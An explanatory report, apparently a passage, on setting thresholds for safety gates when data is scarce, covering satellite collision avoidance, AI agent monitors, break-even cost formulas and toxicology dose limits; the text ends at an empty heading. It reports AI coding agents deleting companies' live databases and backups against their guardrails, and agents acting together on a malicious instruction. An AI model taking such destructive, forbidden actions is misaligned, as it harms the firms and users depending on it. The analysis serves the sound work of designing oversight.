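# Setting thresholds for safety gates when data is scarce

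## What is a safety gate, and what goes into its threshold?

A safety gate is a rule that stops an action, delays it or sends it for review when a number attached to the action, called the score, crosses a set value, called the threshold. Satellite operators use one to decide when to steer a spacecraft away from debris. Software companies now put gates on AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by running commands themselves. Where accidents are common, an operator can find a good threshold by setting a value, counting what goes wrong and adjusting. But many of the actions that people most want to gate have produced few accidents or none, so operators have to choose those thresholds with little or no accident data.

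Collision avoidance in orbit shows each part of a safety gate clearly. Tracking networks predict when a satellite will pass close to another object, which engineers call a conjunction, and analysts calculate the probability that the two will collide. That probability is the score. NASA's handbook for satellite operators (2026) recommends evasive action when it exceeds 1 in 10,000. One score can have more than one threshold. According to NASA's *Close Approach Risk Assessment*, a conjunction merits attention once the probability reaches 1 in 10 million.

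### Missed harm and false alarm

A gate can let a harmful action through, which is a missed harm, or stop a harmless one, which is a false alarm. If the gate's score rises with danger, lowering the threshold means it still stops everything it did before, plus any actions that score between the new threshold and the old one. Any harmful actions in that range are no longer missed, and any harmless ones become false alarms. Lowering the threshold therefore never increases missed harms or reduces false alarms. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) notes the same property in a threshold on how much influence one AI agent may have over another, where lowering the threshold can add flagged links but not remove any.

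SpaceX uses a strict threshold for its Starlink satellites, accepting more manoeuvres and fuel use for a smaller chance of a crash. In a filing to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) reported that the satellites move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, which is more than 300 times lower than NASA's threshold. They made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, some of them triggered by extra rules about distance. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) quotes the space safety specialist Tommaso Sgobba, who says that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and shortening their working lives by burning fuel.

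The same trade-off appears in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate with two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous ones. A slower stage then re-examines whatever the filter flagged. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and missed harms rose to 17%. The second stage adds reasoning as well as leniency, so the threshold isn't the only thing that changed, but the two error rates still moved in opposite directions. The 17% represents about nine of the 52 dangerous actions, so a few different cases would change the figure noticeably.

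False alarms can also cause missed harms when a person has to deal with them. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a gate tuned only to avoid machine error trains its users to approve requests without reading them. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports this. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early, but only about 5% of the time when they had already seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own code. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent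 with fatigue.

Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. A better score can.

### Four kinds of score

Early satellite operators had to gate on miss distance, the predicted gap between two objects at their closest. Miss distance is a physical magnitude, like the earthquake magnitude at which some regulators halt fracking. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, explain why this gate worked badly. The same gap is safe if the operator knows both positions precisely but dangerous if the positions are uncertain. Operators couldn't tell which case applied, so they had to use very large distances, and false alarms were so frequent that they assessed close approaches only in special circumstances. The probability of collision accounts for both the gap and the uncertainty, and it became the standard.

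A low probability of harm can be misleading when data is scarce. If tracking is poor, the two objects could be almost anywhere within a large region, and only a small share of the possible positions would put them in contact, so the calculated probability is low. It is also low when tracking is excellent and the objects will clearly miss. In the first case, which engineers call dilution, the probability is low because the positions are uncertain, and better tracking might reveal a real threat.

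A capability test measures what a system can do. Developers of the most advanced AI models use the results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, for example if it can give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that this approach is appealing because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. However, a test may leave out how people will actually use the model. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a dangerous subject, that score alone doesn't give the probability that the model will cause harm.

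The last kind of score, a weighted index, adds up ratings of different things. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes one for banks deciding whether to hand a job to AI. It rates four risks from 0 to 1: lost know-how, lost resilience, exposure to regulators and lost public trust. A rating of 0.70 or higher on any of them rules out full automation. A job that passes all four gates is then tested on the weighted average of its ratings, which has a stricter limit of 0.60. A job rated 0.65 on every risk therefore passes each separate gate but fails the combined one.

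The bank index and NASA's satellite gate use numbers that can't be compared directly. An index value of 0.59 passes and a collision probability of 0.0002 does not, but this doesn't show that banks accept more risk than NASA, because the index is a position on a scale its designers built, while the probability is an expected frequency. Even two scores for the same object can measure different things. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes two common scores for software flaws: CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit it within 30 days. A severe flaw that attackers are unlikely to exploit therefore scores high on CVSS and low on EPSS.

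A score can also lose its meaning when one agent passes it to another. Bhatia and Neuman consider one agent telling another, at a different company, how confident it is that an action matches the user's wishes. The conversation and the reasoning behind the number stay with the first company. They argue that a bare number is worse than none if the recipient simply trusts it, because an agent with no number has to form its own judgement.

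### What goes into the threshold

Four inputs can inform the choice of a value.

- **Reversal cost** is what it costs to undo an action once it proves wrong. Bhatia and Neuman would make reversibility the main anchor for any threshold, because it determines whether a mistake has a remedy at all.
- **Damage onset** is the level of exposure or force at which harm begins to appear at a stated frequency. Physical tests can sometimes locate such a level: NASA draws on experiments that smashed satellites in a vacuum chamber to estimate the masses and speeds at which a collision shatters both objects instead of cratering the larger one.
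- **The incident record** is the count of harmful events together with the number of actions or hours in which they could have occurred. No accidents in 40 flights is a very different record from no accidents in 40 million.
- **Tolerance** is the frequency and size of harm that those responsible, or those exposed, are willing to accept.

The incident record is usually the weakest of these for powerful actions, because some of the actions are new and others have a long history but rarely go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers lack that history and may face new kinds of failure. Satellites almost never collide, so Hejduk and Snow conclude that nobody can calculate a true rate of missed harms for the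 collision gate.

Restrictions already in place also remove evidence. Once a satellite has moved aside, no one can find out whether it would have been hit, so the true false alarm rate can't be known either. Hejduk and Snow instead count how often a rule would require action. Half a day before closest approach, at altitudes of 600 to 800 kilometres, the 1 in 10,000 rule flags about one conjunction per satellite per year. A more cautious rule, which requires the region of uncertainty around the predicted gap to stay clear of the satellites' combined size, flags about 75. Between 350 and 500 kilometres, the figures are 8 and 248. These counts measure the burden on operators but not how many collisions either rule would prevent.

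Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous commands because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to catch and label it. Labels can also be doubtful. According to Bhatia and Neuman, nobody can observe whether an action matched what the user wanted, even afterwards, and a lack of complaints may show only what users put up with.

### Derived and chosen numbers

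A derived number is calculated from stated inputs, so anyone who accepts the inputs and the method has to accept the result. A chosen number is a decision that a reasonable person with the same evidence could have made differently.

NASA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 is chosen. NASA states that the value depends on how much risk an operator will tolerate and how many conjunctions it can handle, and defends the usual figure on the grounds that the industry has converged on it and that it has balanced safety against disruption. The handbook also sets a target for the probability that should remain after a manoeuvre, and this number is derived. A 2019 study by Hall found that returns begin to diminish once a manoeuvre has cut the probability by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32. Applying that cut to the threshold gives

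10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹·⁵ = 10⁻⁵·⁵ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 3.2 in a million. The arithmetic is sound, but it starts from the chosen 1 in 10,000. An operator who preferred 1 in 100,000 would get a target ten times lower by the same steps. Nor does the study oblige anyone to stop where returns begin to diminish. NASA judged that a sensible place to set the minimum.

Hejduk and Snow outline a way for an operator to derive the 1 in 10,000 threshold as well. Suppose a satellite has a 4 in 10,000 chance over its lifetime of being struck by a trackable object, and a given gate would catch 90% of true collisions. The remaining risk is one tenth of the original, or 4 in 100,000. An operator with a target for lifetime risk can work backwards from it to see which gates are good enough. Setting that target still takes a value judgement, because facts about how often a collision will happen do not by themselves settle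 how often is too often. But people can debate a lifetime risk of losing a satellite more sensibly than a cut-off on a technical score.

Most thresholds mix calculation and choice in this way. The break-even probability, at which checking an action costs as much as it is expected to save, depends on the cost someone assigned to the harm. The bank index gives scores to two decimal places, but Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call its weights "an expert configuration, not a derived constant". Parisel writes that calibration data inform the threshold on agents' influence but "do not mechanically determine its value". He recommends that whoever selects the value record their reasons and the data they consulted.

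### An example: the agent that deletes records

The same mistake can do very different amounts of damage, as two incidents show. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how a Claude Code agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs courses. The cloud provider restored it within 24 hours. On 24 April 2026, a different coding agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS and its backups with a single command, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The command deleted both because the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

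Suppose a firm lets an AI agent delete customer records, for instance when a customer closes an account. Each deletion has a score, which is the estimated probability that the deletion is wrong. If the score is above a threshold, the gate sends the deletion to a person for review.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Human review of one deletion | $20 |
| Cost of a wrong deletion if a backup exists | $500 |
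| Cost of a wrong deletion if no backup exists | $10,000 |
| Incident record | 400 deletions logged, none wrong |
| Expected volume | 20,000 deletions a year |

The 400 clean deletions limit how high the error rate can plausibly be, but they don't show that it is zero. The yearly volume matters because small risks add up. Hugh Lewis, a space sustainability researcher, told Pultarova that each Starlink manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, which is negligible until the satellites have made a million manoeuvres. The table doesn't include a tolerance. The firm's managers have yet to decide how many wrong deletions a year they and their customers could accept, and they can't work that out from the log.

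## How does the cost of undoing an action set the threshold?

The firm in the deletion example could send every deletion to a person for review, or none, or only those with a high enough score. Reviewing all 20,000 deletions at $20 each would cost $400,000 a year, most of it spent on sound deletions. If the firm reviewed none, it would pay for every mistake. The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs, which depends largely on whether the firm can undo the deletion.

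### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a particular deletion is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong deletion goes ahead. L is the reversal cost plus the residual loss, which is the harm that remains after the firm has undone or compensated for everything it can. The expected loss from letting the deletion run without review is therefore pL.

Review costs C, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. Reviewers also miss things, so let e be the share of wrong deletions they catch. With review, the firm pays C every time and still loses L when a wrong deletion slips past, for an expected cost of C + p(1 − e)L. The two options cost the same when

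pL = C + p(1 − e)L,

which simplifies to

p* = C / (eL).

This is the break-even probability. If the score is an accurate probability of harm, setting the gate's threshold at p* minimizes expected cost.

Suppose for now that reviewers catch every wrong deletion, so e = 1. With a backup, a wrong deletion costs $500 and p* is 20/500, or 4%. Without one, it costs $10,000 and p* is 0.2%. A deletion with a 1% chance of being wrong should run unreviewed if a backup exists, because the expected loss is only $5. Without a backup, the expected loss is $100, and a $20 review is well worth it. If the firm used 4% for all deletions, it would let through some without backups that carry expected losses of up to $400. If it used 0.2%, it would sometimes spend $20 reviewing a deletion with a backup to avoid an expected loss of $1.

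The same arithmetic gives the value of the backup. For a deletion with a 1% chance of error, the cheapest option without a backup is the $20 review. With a backup, it is to accept the $5 expected loss, so the backup is worth up to $15 for each such deletion.

The formula is useful when data is scarce because the firm can calculate p* without an incident record. It can get C from its payroll and much of L from a practice restore. It still needs a record to check the scores, since a score of 1% is only useful if about one in a hundred deletions with that score is wrong.

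### Origins in medicine and machine learning

Doctors face a similar choice when they aren't sure a patient has a disease and the treatment can do harm. *The threshold model revisited* explains a model by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. If treatment does harm H to a patient without the disease and brings net benefit B to a patient with it, this threshold is H/(H + B). A treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm is worth giving when the probability of disease is above 10%.

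*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) then added the option of a diagnostic test, which gives two thresholds. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between.

A safety gate can have two thresholds for the same reason, with review in place of the test and refusal in place of treatment. Suppose that refusing a sound deletion costs the firm $100, because someone has to handle the request another way, and that reviewers catch 90% of wrong deletions. If there is no backup, review is cheaper than letting the deletion run once p, the probability that the deletion is wrong, exceeds 20/(0.9 × 10,000), or about 0.22%. Refusing costs (1 − p) × $100 on average, while reviewing costs $20 + p × $1,000, because one wrong deletion in ten still gets through. These are equal when p is about 7.3%,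 and above that the firm should refuse. With a backup, refusal is cheapest only above 53%.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out the same principle for programs that sort cases into classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. The program should choose the class with the lowest expected cost, given the cost of each correct and incorrect prediction. For two classes, this gives a probability threshold of a/(a + b), where a is how much more a false alarm costs than a correct pass, and b is how much more a missed harm costs than a correct stop. In the deletion example, a is C and b is eL − C, so the threshold is again C/(eL).

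Elkan also says that a cost table makes sense only if a wrong prediction costs more than a right one. For the deletion gate, this means eL must be greater than C. If restoring a record costs $15 and reviewing its deletion costs $20, no score justifies a review, because the firm would spend less by fixing every mistake afterwards.

### Estimating the loss: the PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS incident, in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database and its backups, shows how difficult L can be to estimate. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, and its founder, Jer Crane, first wrote that three months of reservations were gone. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, after which Crane confirmed that the data was back. The cloud provider, Railway, had kept separate disaster backups at another site.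 *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive as saying that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), also says the customer has all its data back.

The restoration itself was quick, so most of the known harm was residual loss, which a log would miss if it recorded only whether the data was restored. While the data was missing, some rental firms couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect cars, according to Live Science. PocketOS staff began reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and the company contacted lawyers.

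Before the incident, a PocketOS manager would have struggled to tell whether such a deletion could be undone. Abdelwahab explains that Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but carried out the same deletion immediately if a program requested it. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), and a Railway employee replied that a deletion requested by a program was immediate and permanent. The disaster backups existed, but customers had little reason to count on them. The threshold for such an action should therefore reflect how likely recovery looked beforehand, even though PocketOS turned out to be lucky.

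The deletion example can include this uncertainty. If one backup in 20 fails to restore, the expected cost of a wrong deletion is 0.95 × $500 + 0.05 × $10,000, or $975, and the break-even probability falls from 4% to about 2.1%. The relevant failure rate is the rate after a wrong deletion, because the command that deletes the data may also delete a backup that would survive any ordinary disk fault.

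Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. The delay lowers L for customers who notice a mistaken deletion in time, but p stays the same because the delay doesn't make an agent more careful.

### The value of waiting

Another way to learn more before acting is to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Waiting would let developers take into account anything people learned about the area's value before deciding whether to build. The threshold for an irreversible action should therefore be higher than a simple comparison of expected benefits and costs would set, even if the decision-maker doesn't mind risk.

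Suppose an action pays 10 if it is safe and loses 60 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 10%. Acting now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.

This is positive, so a simple cost-benefit test would approve it. Now suppose that waiting costs 1 and reveals whether the action is harmful. The decision-maker can go ahead only if it is safe, which is worth

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

Acting now would throw away 5.

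If the decision-maker can undo the harm at a cost of r, acting now is worth 9 − 0.1r. This exceeds 8, the value of waiting, only when r is below 10. The break-even formula gives the same answer. With C = 1 and L = 60, the threshold is about 1.7%, far below the 10% chance of harm, so waiting is better. With L = 10, the threshold is exactly 10%, so acting and waiting are equally good.

Waiting has value only if it brings information. If the delay reveals nothing, waiting is worth 2, less than acting at once. If the delay exposes a harmful action with probability e, waiting is worth 2 + 6e, so it is better than acting at once only when e is above one in six. This condition can be hard to meet when harm is rare, because another year without an accident may reveal very little. Anyone who asks for a delay should be able to say what they expect to find out. Some facts emerge only when somebody acts,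 and in those cases a small trial that can be undone may reveal more than waiting.

### Does allowing for reversibility reduce harm?

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI agents in runs of 20 actions each. Of these actions, 58% only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. For each action, a controller could let it run, have software verify it, try it in an isolated copy of the system (a sandbox) or ask a human to approve it. The controller chose the option with the lowest sum of remaining expected harm and cost, which extends the break-even calculation to several kinds of check. It could sandbox only reversible changes, and it asked for human approval only for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

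Zhang and colleagues counted a run as harmful if at least one action failed and the consequence was 0.45 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. With no gate, 32.76% of runs were harmful. A gate that ranked actions only by their probability of failure reduced this to 14.75%, and the CASEL controller reduced it to 7.02% with the same amount of computation. Without the part that matches the check to the action's reversibility, CASEL's rate was 15.53%.

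That last comparison overstates how much knowing reversibility helps. Removing that knowledge also removed sandboxing and human approval, leaving only verification, which missed 42% of failures. Verifying every action in the same simulation still left 15.47% of runs harmful, so verification alone could not do much better than 15.53%. The result mainly supports having stronger checks than verification available for actions that change something.

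A simpler rule did about as well. It ranked actions by the probability of failure multiplied by the size of the consequence, and gave the highest-ranked actions the strongest check available. Only 5.82% of its runs were harmful, but it sent 12.6% of actions to a human, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. It still used reversibility to decide between a sandbox and a human.

The simulation ranks these rules using assumed values for how well each check works, and nobody has measured those values in real systems. Halving the effectiveness of every check raised CASEL's share of harmful runs to 21.0%. Errors in the estimates also affected the share, which was 16.6% when the estimated probabilities were halved and 18.8% when the estimated consequences were halved. The main comparison left out the paper's separate statistical rule for setting a threshold.

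Earlier risk measures for AI agents included reversibility as one factor among several, but Bhatia and Neuman want it to be the main anchor. A firm can find out in advance whether it has a working way to undo an action, even if it never learns whether the action was what the user wanted.

Reversibility alone isn't enough, however, because it leaves out the size of the loss. A nonrefundable $5 booking fee isn't worth a $20 review, while an outage that engineers can fully repair may cost thousands of dollars. L covers both cases. An experiment in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the probability of error matters too. Its gate looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action an agent proposes, rates each step from 0 to 1, and gives the sequence the rating of its weakest step. It refuses the action if that rating is below 0.80, however likely the action is to be right.

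Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward, which reflects how well the agents completed their tasks, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, the two models that did best without a gate lost more than half their reward, falling from 0.455 to 0.213 and from 0.383 to 0.173. One possible explanation, which the experiment can't confirm, is that competent agents make fewer mistakes, so a gate that ignores the probability of error blocks more of their good work. Reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so these figures show how the gate affected task completion but not whether its refusals were worthwhile.

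### When many agents act at once

The break-even calculation treats each action separately, which can go badly wrong if one event prompts many agents to act. The second simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) models 50 purchasing agents at one company. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. The company recovers three quarters of an order's value on average, so a typical $15,000 order leaves about $3,750 unrecovered. Then a supplier's price alert gives every agent a reason to buy at the same time.

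Each order passed its own gate, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, with losses averaging 2.4 times the limit. Losses stayed within the limit with ten agents, but reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 and 48 times with 1,000. Mohammadi kept the limit at $250,000 as the fleet grew, and each agent added about $12,000 of loss, so the multiples rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents. The 48-fold figure therefore comes from adding up losses across agents, which a gate that checks one order at a time cannot do.

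Mohammadi's alternative is a running total, which he calls an irreversibility budget. Before each order, the system estimates a high but plausible residual loss, set at 52% of the order's value, and adds it to the total. It refuses any order that would take the total over the limit. In the simulation, this kept actual losses at about half the limit for every size of fleet, but it also refused most of the purchases that the alert triggered. A circuit breaker, which stops the agents once observed losses reach the limit, did worse. When losses were reported late, actual losses reached 2.2 times the limit before the breaker acted, and by then nobody could reverse the orders.

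The budget depends on accurate loss estimates. When the system charged the budget half the correct amount for each order, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. A shared cause can also make every loss larger at once. In one test, the event that set off the buying also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs even though the running total still looked safe.

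Mohammadi also searched 38,452 recorded runs from two public sets of agent tests for evidence that agents act together. When agents with different jobs encountered the same malicious instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. In the deletion example, a fault that makes closed and active accounts look alike could cause thousands of wrong deletions in an hour, each with a score below 4%.

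A running limit can also do harm when there is no common cause. When Zhang and colleagues added one to their controller, the share of harmful runs rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing. Once an agent had reached the limit, the controller used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run. The two results are compatible, because the CASEL limit covered a single agent's 20 actions and Mohammadi's covered a whole fleet responding to one event. The case for a running limit is strongest where a single cause can affect many agents. The firm has to set the limit according to its own tolerance, since no reversal cost determines it.

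### When stopping is the irreversible step

In the cases so far, stopping an action has caused a fixed and fairly small loss. Bhatia and Neuman give an example in which the loss is much larger. A user asks an AI assistant to rent an apartment. The assistant pays a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's entire bank history and biometric identification, far more than the user agreed to share. A security monitor detects the violation and halts the process. The gate has worked by the usual standards, but the user has lost both the deposit and the apartment.

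A person in its position could have argued with the agency or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should have offered the user that choice before stopping, with a short summary of what it had already done and what the user stood to lose. They admit that the user may be asleep or offline when the question arrives.

The lost deposit belongs in C in the break-even formula. If review costs $20 and a pause would forfeit a $480 deposit, C is $500, and the break-even probability is 25 times as high as it was before the assistant paid. A firm designing such a process should therefore put its gates before the first payment or message that nobody can take back. In this case, the firm should pay the agency only after asking what documents it requires.

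Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also applies to refusal, because it favours whichever option leaves more choices open. That is often inaction, but not always. Waiting to sign a lease can lose the property to another tenant, just as cutting down a forest removes the option of keeping it. Anyone who uses the value of waiting to justify a strict gate should check what the delay will make impossible.

### Tired reviewers and cheap recovery

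The 4% and 0.2% thresholds hold only if reviewers catch every wrong deletion. Real reviewers can catch far fewer. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later on. Catch rates that low would greatly change the break-even probability.

| Share of wrong deletions caught | Break-even with a backup | Break-even without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 0.2% |
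| 50% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 17% | 24% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 80% | 4% |

If a reviewer catches only 5% of wrong deletions, review provides so little protection that a firm with a backup should let almost everything run. Fatigue also makes e depend on the threshold, because a lower threshold gives reviewers more deletions to check. One person reviewing all 20,000 deletions would see about 80 per working day, well past the point at which Anthropic's testers had begun to approve nearly everything. The firm needs to measure e at the workload it expects, for instance by slipping deliberately wrong deletions into the queue. Fatigue could also make CASEL's lower number of approvals more valuable than the simulation suggests, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval stops 96% of failures no matter how many requests people receive.

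When a firm adds a backup, the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 4%, so under the formula it should check less. Bhatia and Neuman warn that developers may take this too far and stop trying to prevent mistakes that the system can undo. They compare this to the disputed claim that seat belts lead people to drive less carefully, and present it as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in AI agents. Checking less is reasonable if whoever sets the threshold also bears the losses from mistakes. The danger is greatest when a developer saves the cost of review and the customers bear any loss that remains after recovery, because the developer's L is then smaller than the true one.

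The proposed remedy is to count every reversal against the agent that made it necessary, even if the recovery was perfect, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. This would also help with the shortage of data. A firm can learn as much about the agent's error rate from a wrong deletion that it restores from a backup as from one that destroys a record permanently, and the restored deletion does far less damage.

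### Losses too large to price

If L is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and every action with any chance of causing the loss has to go to review. Since reviewers are imperfect, the expected loss after review is also infinite, so the gate would have to refuse all of these actions. If refusal also has some chance of leading to an equally terrible outcome, every option has an infinite expected loss, and the formula can't rank them.

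Most losses that people call priceless have an upper limit. If the worst deletion could destroy a firm worth $10 million, the break-even probability for a $20 review is 2 in a million. That threshold is very strict, but it still lets some actions through.

The firm often doesn't need an exact value for L either. It can use a deletion's score to calculate the flip point, the loss at which the decision changes. For a deletion with a 0.1% chance of being wrong and a reviewer who catches every error, the flip point is $20/0.001, or $20,000. Managers then only have to judge whether the mistake could cost more than that.

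The flip point is less useful when the stakes are extreme, because it depends on a score that the firm can't check. From a log of 400 clean deletions, the firm can't tell whether the error rate is 2 in a million or 1 in 1,000. If a wrong deletion could end the business, the firm has to either review every deletion of that kind or remove the agent's permission to make them.

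## How do you find the level at which damage begins?

The break-even formula works only if the gate's score is a probability of harm. Many gates instead measure a physical quantity, such as the dose of a chemical or the strength of ground shaking, so somebody has to work out how much harm each level does. Harm rarely starts at a single level. Some rats fall ill at a dose that others tolerate, and some chimneys crack in a tremor that leaves others intact. The onset of damage therefore has to be defined as the level at which a stated fraction of the animals or structures is harmed. Toxicologists and engineers have each developed a method for estimating that level, but both methods are least reliable for the small fractions that matter most for safety.

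### The highest dose with no observed effect

In a typical toxicity study, researchers give several groups of animals different doses and leave a control group unexposed. The traditional estimate of where damage begins is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the researchers find no evidence of harm. This usually means they find no statistically significant difference from the controls.

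A small study can miss a real effect, which makes the NOAEL too high. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) warn of this in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Suppose a dose makes 20% of animals ill, and the illness never occurs without it. With 10 animals in each group, the usual test for small samples (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, at the 5% level) finds a significant difference only if at least four dosed animals fall ill. That happens about 12% of the time, so the test misses the harm about 88% of the time. With 50 animals in each group, five sick animals are enough, and the test detects the harm about 98% of the time. A manufacturer that wants a high limit therefore has a reason to prefer a small study.

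Even a group with no sick animals at all leaves room for a lot of harm. If the true rate of illness is p, the chance of seeing none in 10 animals is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

For 50 animals the same calculation gives 5.8%. EFSA's scientists calculated similar limits for past assessments by comparing the animals at the NOAEL with the controls. The evidence behind two of these NOAELs was very different. For the pesticide famoxadone, the dose could have caused cataracts in as many as 29% of the animals that would not otherwise have developed them. For another pesticide, spinosad, the limit for a thyroid effect was only 2.7%.

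A NOAEL can also be too low, because it has to be one of the doses the researchers tested. If harm begins at 90 units and they tested 10 and 100, the NOAEL will probably be 10. Despite these problems, the NOAEL remains the most common starting point for pesticide limits, and EU rules require it, according to EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies*.

### The benchmark dose

In 1984 Kenny Crump proposed an alternative, the benchmark dose, which uses the results from every group. Researchers choose a response level, such as a 10% increase in illness, and fit a curve that relates dose to response. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches the chosen level. To allow for uncertainty, they use the BMDL, the lower end of an interval around that dose, as the starting point for a safe limit.

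More and colleagues work through a two-year study of a thyroid abnormality in rats. It appeared in 6 of 50 controls, 6 of 50 rats given 3 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, 34 of 50 given 12 mg and 42 of 50 given 30 mg. The NOAEL is 3 mg, since that group did no worse than the controls. For the benchmark dose, EFSA measures the response as extra risk, which is the share of otherwise unaffected animals that the dose harms:

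extra risk at dose x = (P(x) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)),

where P(x) is the share of animals affected at dose x. Since 12% of the controls had the abnormality, an extra risk of 10% corresponds to a rate of 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.88, or 20.8%. The fitted curve reaches this rate at about 4.2 mg, with a 90% interval from 2.1 to 8.3 mg. The BMDL is therefore 2.1 mg.

With fewer rats, the interval would normally be wider and its lower end closer to zero. Weak evidence then leads to a stricter limit, which removes the incentive to run a small study.

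EFSA chose the usual 10% mainly because most studies can't detect a smaller increase. A lower response level would force researchers to rely on a part of the curve where they have no observations. The figure also matches past practice, because several reviews found that the harm a study could have missed at a NOAEL was typically close to 10%. Neither reason implies that harming one animal in ten is acceptable. Measurements such as body weight have no standard level, and EFSA asks experts to judge how large a change would matter biologically. This choice and the choice of statistical model can both alter the result significantly, according to a reanalysis of studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals (*Selection of the critical effect size alters hazard characterization*).

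Several curves may fit the tested doses equally well but give different estimates at lower doses. EFSA's method averages eight kinds of curve for yes-or-no effects, giving more weight to those that fit better. Averaging can't replace missing data. In EFSA's simulations, the true benchmark dose was 0.229 and each group had 20 animals. When the doses ran from 0.025 to 0.4, the estimated interval was 0.18 to 0.27. When the lowest dose was 3, every exposed group already had the maximum response, and the interval was 0.04 to 1.9.

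Since 2022 EFSA has recommended Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible beforehand. *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with the older one on simulated data based on a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. EFSA treats an interval as suspiciously wide if its upper end is more than 50 times its lower end. The intervals were narrower than this for 83% of the Bayesian estimates and 3% of the older method's.

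A narrow interval can still be wrong. In the badly spaced simulation, EFSA also tried a narrow prior centred on 0.139 instead of the true value of 0.229. The interval shrank to 0.12–0.16, which excluded the true value. When data is this scarce, the prior largely determines the answer, so readers need to know where it came from. EFSA advises against adding an informative prior or raising the response level afterwards just to narrow the interval.

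Very wide intervals also occur in practice. EFSA's *Update of the scientific opinion on tetrabromobisphenol A (TBBPA)*, a flame retardant, reports a benchmark dose of 141 mg per kilogram a day from a behavioural test in rodents, with an interval from 3.5 to 656 mg, so the upper end is 187 times the lower. In such cases, More and colleagues recommend that experts consider alternatives to the BMDL, including the most likely benchmark dose or, as a last resort, the NOAEL. They admit that the cut-off of 50 has no basis in statistical theory.

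### The 100-fold safety factor

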